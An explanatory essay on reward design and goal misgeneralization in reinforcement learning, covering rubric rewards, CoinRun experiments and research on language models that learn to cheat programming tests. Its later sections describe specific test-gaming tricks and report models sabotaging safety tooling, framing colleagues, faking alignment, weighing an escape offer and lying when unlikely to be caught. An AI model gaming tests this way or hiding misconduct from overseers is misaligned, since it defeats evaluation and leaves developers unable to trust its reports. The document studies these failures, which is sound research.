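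A *rubric* is a more specific list of criteria, often written for a single question, like an examiner's marking scheme. For a question about a headache, the criteria might include whether the reply asks how long the headache has lasted and whether it mentions the symptoms that need urgent care. A judge model scores the reply on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into a reward.

The written criteria are a small part of such a reward function. A criterion like "mentions symptoms that need urgent care" is useful only because the judge model learned from text what those words mean and which symptoms they cover. Pretraining therefore shapes both the model that writes the reply and the reward function that scores it.

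### What one number loses

Most systems combine the rubric scores with fixed weights. Suppose a judge gives one reply 10 for fluency, 10 for layout and 2 for answering the question, and gives another reply 7 on all three. With equal weights, the first reply wins by 22 to 21 although it fails at the main task.

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that fixed weights cause this kind of imbalance during training. Models soon satisfy easy criteria such as fluency, but keep being rewarded for them while harder criteria remain unmet. Their method estimates how far the better replies in a group already satisfy each criterion, as a number P from 0 to 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)². If P is 0.9 for fluency and layout and 0.3 for answering the question, the multipliers are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. Answering the question then gets 96% of the total weight,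 and the second reply gets a much higher reward.

The researchers trained three models and tested each on six benchmarks. The better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, though the average gains were modest, at 1.4 to 2.5 points depending on the model. The method still produces a single number, so keeping the weights fixed while the model changed was a bigger problem than using a scalar reward. A human trainer makes a similar adjustment by raising the standard as an animal improves.

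Rewarding the weakest criterion solved the delivery robot's problem in theory, but it did worse than fixed weights here. On the smallest model, it averaged 40.6 points, compared with 43.5 for equal weights. Huang and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but a reward that depends only on the lowest score doesn't increase when other scores improve.

A single reward number also may not show which action led to it. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. For one question, the model has to identify Burma's monarch of 1171–1174, then the monarch's father, then the father's dynasty. Two attempts may both end in a wrong answer and receive a reward of 0, even though one found two of the three facts and the other found none.

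The researchers built 14,000 questions from known facts, so a program could check which searches had found something useful. They compared two ways of rewarding those searches. The first added a bonus for the facts found to the reward for the whole attempt, which also credited any useless searches in it. The second gave the credit for a fact only to the words of the search that found it. Rewarding the final answer alone gave an average score of 51.3% on a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, compared with 52.6% for the bonus and 54.3% for the targeted credit.

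This partly answers Karpathy's complaint that nobody has a good automatic way to give partial credit. It works here because the questions came with a list of the facts needed to answer them, which few questions have. The researchers used the same tests to make decisions while developing the method, so the differences might be smaller on new tests.

### Correction in words

A rubric contains a lot of information, and the judge may explain its scores in detail, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the final number. Other methods let the model learn from the words, through something like the "unemotional" channels that Turing wanted.

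GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. A language model reads records of failed attempts, with error messages or a judge's comments, then writes down what went wrong and proposes better instructions. If a search system keeps looking up the same fact, for example, the language model might add an instruction to search for whatever is still missing. In the researchers' tests, GEPA beat group-scored reinforcement learning by as much as 20 percentage points and used as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts.

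GEPA still uses scores to choose which instructions to keep for the next round. But it only needs them to choose among a few candidates, and the content of the changes comes from the comments. The model's weights also stay the same, so the gain is limited to what the model can do with better instructions.

In 2026, Jonas Hübotter and colleagues found a way to train such feedback into a model's weights. After the model writes a program that fails, their method gives the model the error message, and the model recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt. The faulty line now gets a lower probability. Training then shifts the probabilities the model assigns without the message towards these revised ones. Each token in a failed attempt therefore gets its own correction, whereas group scoring would give them all the same score. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret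 the message, so it should work better on models that have already learned a lot from text.

### Teaching values before reward

If pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, it may also be a better stage than reward training for establishing its values. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers now work in the wrong order, first training a capable model on text by all kinds of authors, then using reward to add a thin layer of good behaviour that users can bypass with a clever prompt.

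One proposal is to rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single narrator. For example, the model would read *Moby Dick* introduced by someone who says they are reading it today, and learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple material would come before difficult moral cases, as in a child's education. The aim is to make knowledge and values hard to separate, so that removing the values would also damage the model's abilities.

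Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, and the comparison with a child is limited because a child is kind to someone and sees what happens, whereas the model only learns to predict text in which a narrator does these things. The model could learn to predict this narrator very well and still continue a villain's speech when prompted to.

Other researchers have tested more limited versions of the idea. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labelled pretraining text as acceptable or unacceptable and later asked the model for the acceptable kind. It produced offensive text much less often than a model trained on the same material without labels. Cameron Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model cut its rate of misaligned choices in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after the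 usual later training but didn't disappear. These results make the proposal more plausible, though Tice's model is far smaller than those people use every day.

Reward would probably still play a part in raising a model. Nobody could rewrite trillions of words of training text by hand, so Aydin and colleagues suggest using an existing language model. That model would have got its values largely from reward training, and the new model would learn those values by predicting the rewritten text.

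## CoinRun and test-cheating coders: one reward, several learned behaviours

Two agents can earn the same reward throughout training and still behave differently afterwards. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner's dock is beside the front door during training, one robot might learn to find the dock and another to find the door. Researchers have deliberately produced this situation in a video game, and have found something similar in language models that cheat on programming tests.

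### A coin that always lay on the right

CoinRun is a simple platform game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin, which gave a reward of 10, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but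 uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

A later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character running right will often bump into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small lead may just mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept going after passing it.

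Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, this agent had the right reward function, but it scored badly by it as soon as the coin moved.

### Why more of the same training would not have helped

In the training levels, the character reached the coin and the end of the level together. Rewards of 10 for the coin and 10 for reaching the end would therefore have been identical at every step and produced the same policy-gradient updates. The agent learned whichever goal was easier for its network to pick up, which seems to have been running right.

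Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and doing it in more levels helped further.

A rough calculation shows why so little variation can matter. Suppose the coin is moved in 2% of training levels, and an agent that always runs right never dies and picks up a moved coin 55% of the time. Its average reward is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91, less than 1% below the 10 earned by an agent that goes to the coin. But the whole difference comes from levels where the first agent misses the coin and earns 0 instead of 10, and there would be about 900 of those in 100,000 levels.

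In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level still learned to find coins anywhere in it.

In a less encouraging maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a simulated mouse trained with cheese in the top right-hand corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner. A designer can't tell from the reward function how much variation will be enough.

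In another maze, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way). The training reward didn't cover this choice between colour and shape, so it's hard to say that the agent made a mistake.

### Two goals inside one agent

Like AlphaGo Zero, the CoinRun agent had both a policy and a value function, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues checked what each had learned. They gave the value function 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

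The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The value function gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, so a policy consistent with these estimates would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training with a reward for the coin had produced a policy of running right and a value function that assigned high value to walls.

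Langosco and colleagues test whether such a system has a goal at all by checking whether pursuing some goal explains its path better than a fixed rule with no goal behind it. On a small grid, for an agent that went to the goal's old position, the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

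### Cheating on programming tests

Language models start reinforcement learning with far more possible goals than a CoinRun agent does, because the text they learned from describes so many kinds of people. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published a study of what such a model learns when training rewards cheating.

The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it by reward in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. One cheat was to end the program before any test could run, using the exit code that signals success. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. A third was to change the report of the test results.

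The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

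In one test, a customer's request contained a hidden offer from hackers to free the model if it built them a back door. The model declined, but in its written reasoning it weighed the chance to remove its safety constraints against the risk of being caught and decided the risk was too high. A score based only on outward behaviour would have counted this as a pass.

Anthropic tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

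### The same reward with permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues also varied the instructions given to the model during training, while keeping the tests and rewards the same. Some versions strictly forbade cheating, and others said it was acceptable. The Decoder reports that models strictly forbidden to cheat became far more misaligned, whereas permission to cheat greatly reduced the other misbehaviour. Researchers call the permissive version *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic says it uses the technique in training Claude.

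The instruction can have this effect because it is part of the state s in the policy π(a | s). The reward makes cheating more likely *in that situation* and strengthens whatever tendencies in the network produced the cheating. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes the method as teaching a different association between prompts and behaviour.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pretrained model writes as an obedient assistant 99% of the time and as a rule-breaker 1% of the time. If the instruction forbids cheating, the assistant cheats in 1% of its attempts and the rule-breaker in 50%. Cheating by the rule-breaker then makes up 0.5% of all attempts and cheating by the assistant 0.99%, so about a third of the rewarded cheats come from the rule-breaker. If the instruction allows cheating and both cheat half the time, the rule-breaker's share is only 1%. Rewarding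 the same cheats therefore strengthens the rule-breaker in the first case but hardly does so in the second. A real network doesn't divide so neatly into two characters, but the calculation shows how an instruction can change what a model learns from a reward, even though the model never receives the reward as an input.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the clearest independent confirmation. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made wrong so that a model could pass only by cheating. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its role. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Models that learned to cheat with permission scored about as low as models that never learned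 to cheat.

Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether they could give the permission in advance. Before the reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, its scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. (With four or five runs per group, this is the strongest separation possible, at p = 0.008.)

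However, documents could create a new association. After reading that models which cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat made such judgements more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding a link is easier than breaking the one that pretraining has already made between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model in one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

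Other attempts had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found that openly available models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials after one training run and in 39% after another that differed only in its random starting point. Across all their tests, the averages for the two runs were only 12.8% and 10.0%. They saw no clear benefit from giving models permission to cheat, but they later suspected that a training setting used in that test had limited the misalignment.

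In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating led to almost no other misbehaviour. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in environments that called for many different cheats. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. Yet both scored about zero on the misbehaviour tests from Anthropic's study. GPT-OSS did so even when the researchers told it during training that cheating was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable.

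Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. They note that both models do become misaligned when trained to copy insecure code, so they aren't immune to misalignment. The models also had no earlier training on documents about cheating, which may have kept them from associating cheating with a particular kind of character. Whether cheating spreads to other misbehaviour evidently depends on the model and its earlier training as well as on the reward.

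Permission also has a drawback that ordinary tests can miss. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models cheated on arithmetic puzzles almost every time when their prompt contained a hint about the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that other prompts can have the same effect as such a hint. After training with permission, its models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original instruction in form, even if it meant the opposite. These models learned from examples, not reward. The effect was weaker when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear.

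### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

The agent that was rewarded for coins but learned to run right fits Alex Turner's view of reward. He argues that a reward strengthens the processing that led to it, rather than informing the agent how good each outcome is. In his view, the agent ends up pursuing whatever that processing was directed at.

In his example, a person trains a system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is working out where the rubbish is and how to pick it up, so the updates strengthen that thinking. The system may later discover that the button causes the updates. It could then press the button itself, but those updates would turn it into a system that presses buttons, and a system that already aims to clear away rubbish has no reason to do this.

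Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. He is answering the objection that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects agents for high reward. CoinRun supports his argument, since training favoured getting the coin, reaching the end and touching the wall equally.

Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but Turner points out that they require the learner to explore far more than any real agent could. If the results applied to people, and an extremely pleasurable drug existed on the other side of the world, everyone would have to travel there and take it.

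Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, and in 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked a difference between language models and networks that start with random weights. A random network has no concept of reward for training to strengthen, but language models are trained on text about tests, scores and how people cheat on them. If a language model reasons about what the scorer will reward and then succeeds, the update can strengthen that reasoning too. Turner now treats the question as an empirical one.

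Ringer's comparison with breeding from a hundred dogs supports part of this thesis, because it explains how dogs could come to sit without wanting a biscuit. One objection is that a breeder can succeed without knowing what makes a dog sit, whereas a policy-gradient algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight. A closer comparison would be to record one dog's brain while it sits, adjust the connections that contributed, erase its memory of the session and try again.

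This correction shows that Turner's conclusion could fail if the dog was thinking about biscuits when it sat, because the adjustment would also strengthen those thoughts.

### Evidence that models attend to the score

Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments give some support to each side. After training, their models sought reward more often, especially in programming tasks and where it was obvious how the scoring worked. In a maze task, however, the model usually didn't look through the files for the reward function, although it successfully exploited the function on the few occasions when it did look. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a model with a general drive for reward would have tried harder.

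MacDiarmid and colleagues were more worried, and CyberScoop quotes them as finding some support for the concern that models which learn to cheat may develop goals related to reward and pursue them elsewhere. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

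### Rewards for what an observer can see

Steven Byrnes expects the problem to get worse as agents become more capable. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Examples are the score in a game of Go, the result of a programming test and a reward model's rating of a reply. With such a function, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught.

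Suppose an honest answer earns 0, a successful lie earns 2 and a lie that someone detects costs 10. If the probability of detection is p, a lie earns on average

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

which is positive whenever p is below one in six. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to about 2%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. An agent that can estimate p will therefore earn most by lying only when it's unlikely to be caught.

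Developers could set traps by giving the agent what looks like a safe chance to break the rules, then punishing it if it does. Byrnes thinks this would mostly teach the agent to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner who has been punished several times for trying to escape still wants to leave, and would walk out if the guards were gone and the gate was open.

Byrnes argues that an agent won't necessarily learn "don't lie" instead of "don't lie unless nobody will notice" just because the first rule is simpler. He says existing agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions bring more reward. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

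Byrnes and Turner are partly discussing different cases. In Turner's example, the reward always accompanies the cleared rubbish, so training gives the agent no reason to distinguish them. Byrnes considers training in which one can occur without the other and the agent earns more by following the reward. The 2% result from CoinRun is relevant to both cases. A few moved coins were enough to teach agents to follow the coin, and a few undetected lies might also teach a capable agent when lying is safe.

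Byrnes's argument also applies to agents that don't care about their score. An agent that sincerely wanted to write a good scientific paper could still benefit from secretly copying itself onto other computers to run more experiments.

This is a prediction about future systems, and Byrnes admits that his central argument isn't airtight, since an agent may never learn a strategy even if it would earn more reward. He thinks today's language models differ because most of their abilities come from text, and their lies are often obvious enough for developers to train away. His argument would apply to them more directly if they came to learn most of their abilities from reward.

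Byrnes contrasts such rewards with those in the human brain, which he believes depend partly on what a person is thinking. A parent can feel guilty about deceiving a teacher even if the teacher never finds out. A reward function that worked this way would need access to an agent's internal processing, and he doesn't claim to know how to write one.

### Training for conditions that change

The coin experiments suggest that when an agent has to work in changing environments, it helps to vary everything that might change during training. But each variation rules out only the goals that it separates from the intended one. Moving the coin separates the goal of reaching it from the goal of reaching the end of the level, but not from the goal of reaching any round yellow object. A designer has to think of that difference before training can cover it.

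Sometimes training and testing differ only in how common an object is. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent earned reward for opening chests and used up a key on each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

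Variation can't correct a reward that is wrong in the same way everywhere. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their programming tasks different kinds of tests so that no single cheat would work on all of them. But every test ended with a command that reported success or failure, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran these commands with a dummy that always reported success. Faulty rewards are also common outside experiments designed to contain them. TechSpot reports that a review at Anthropic in April 2026 flagged more than 10% of the company's training environments for problems including cheating and broken tasks.

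Testing an agent in more situations has a similar limit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.
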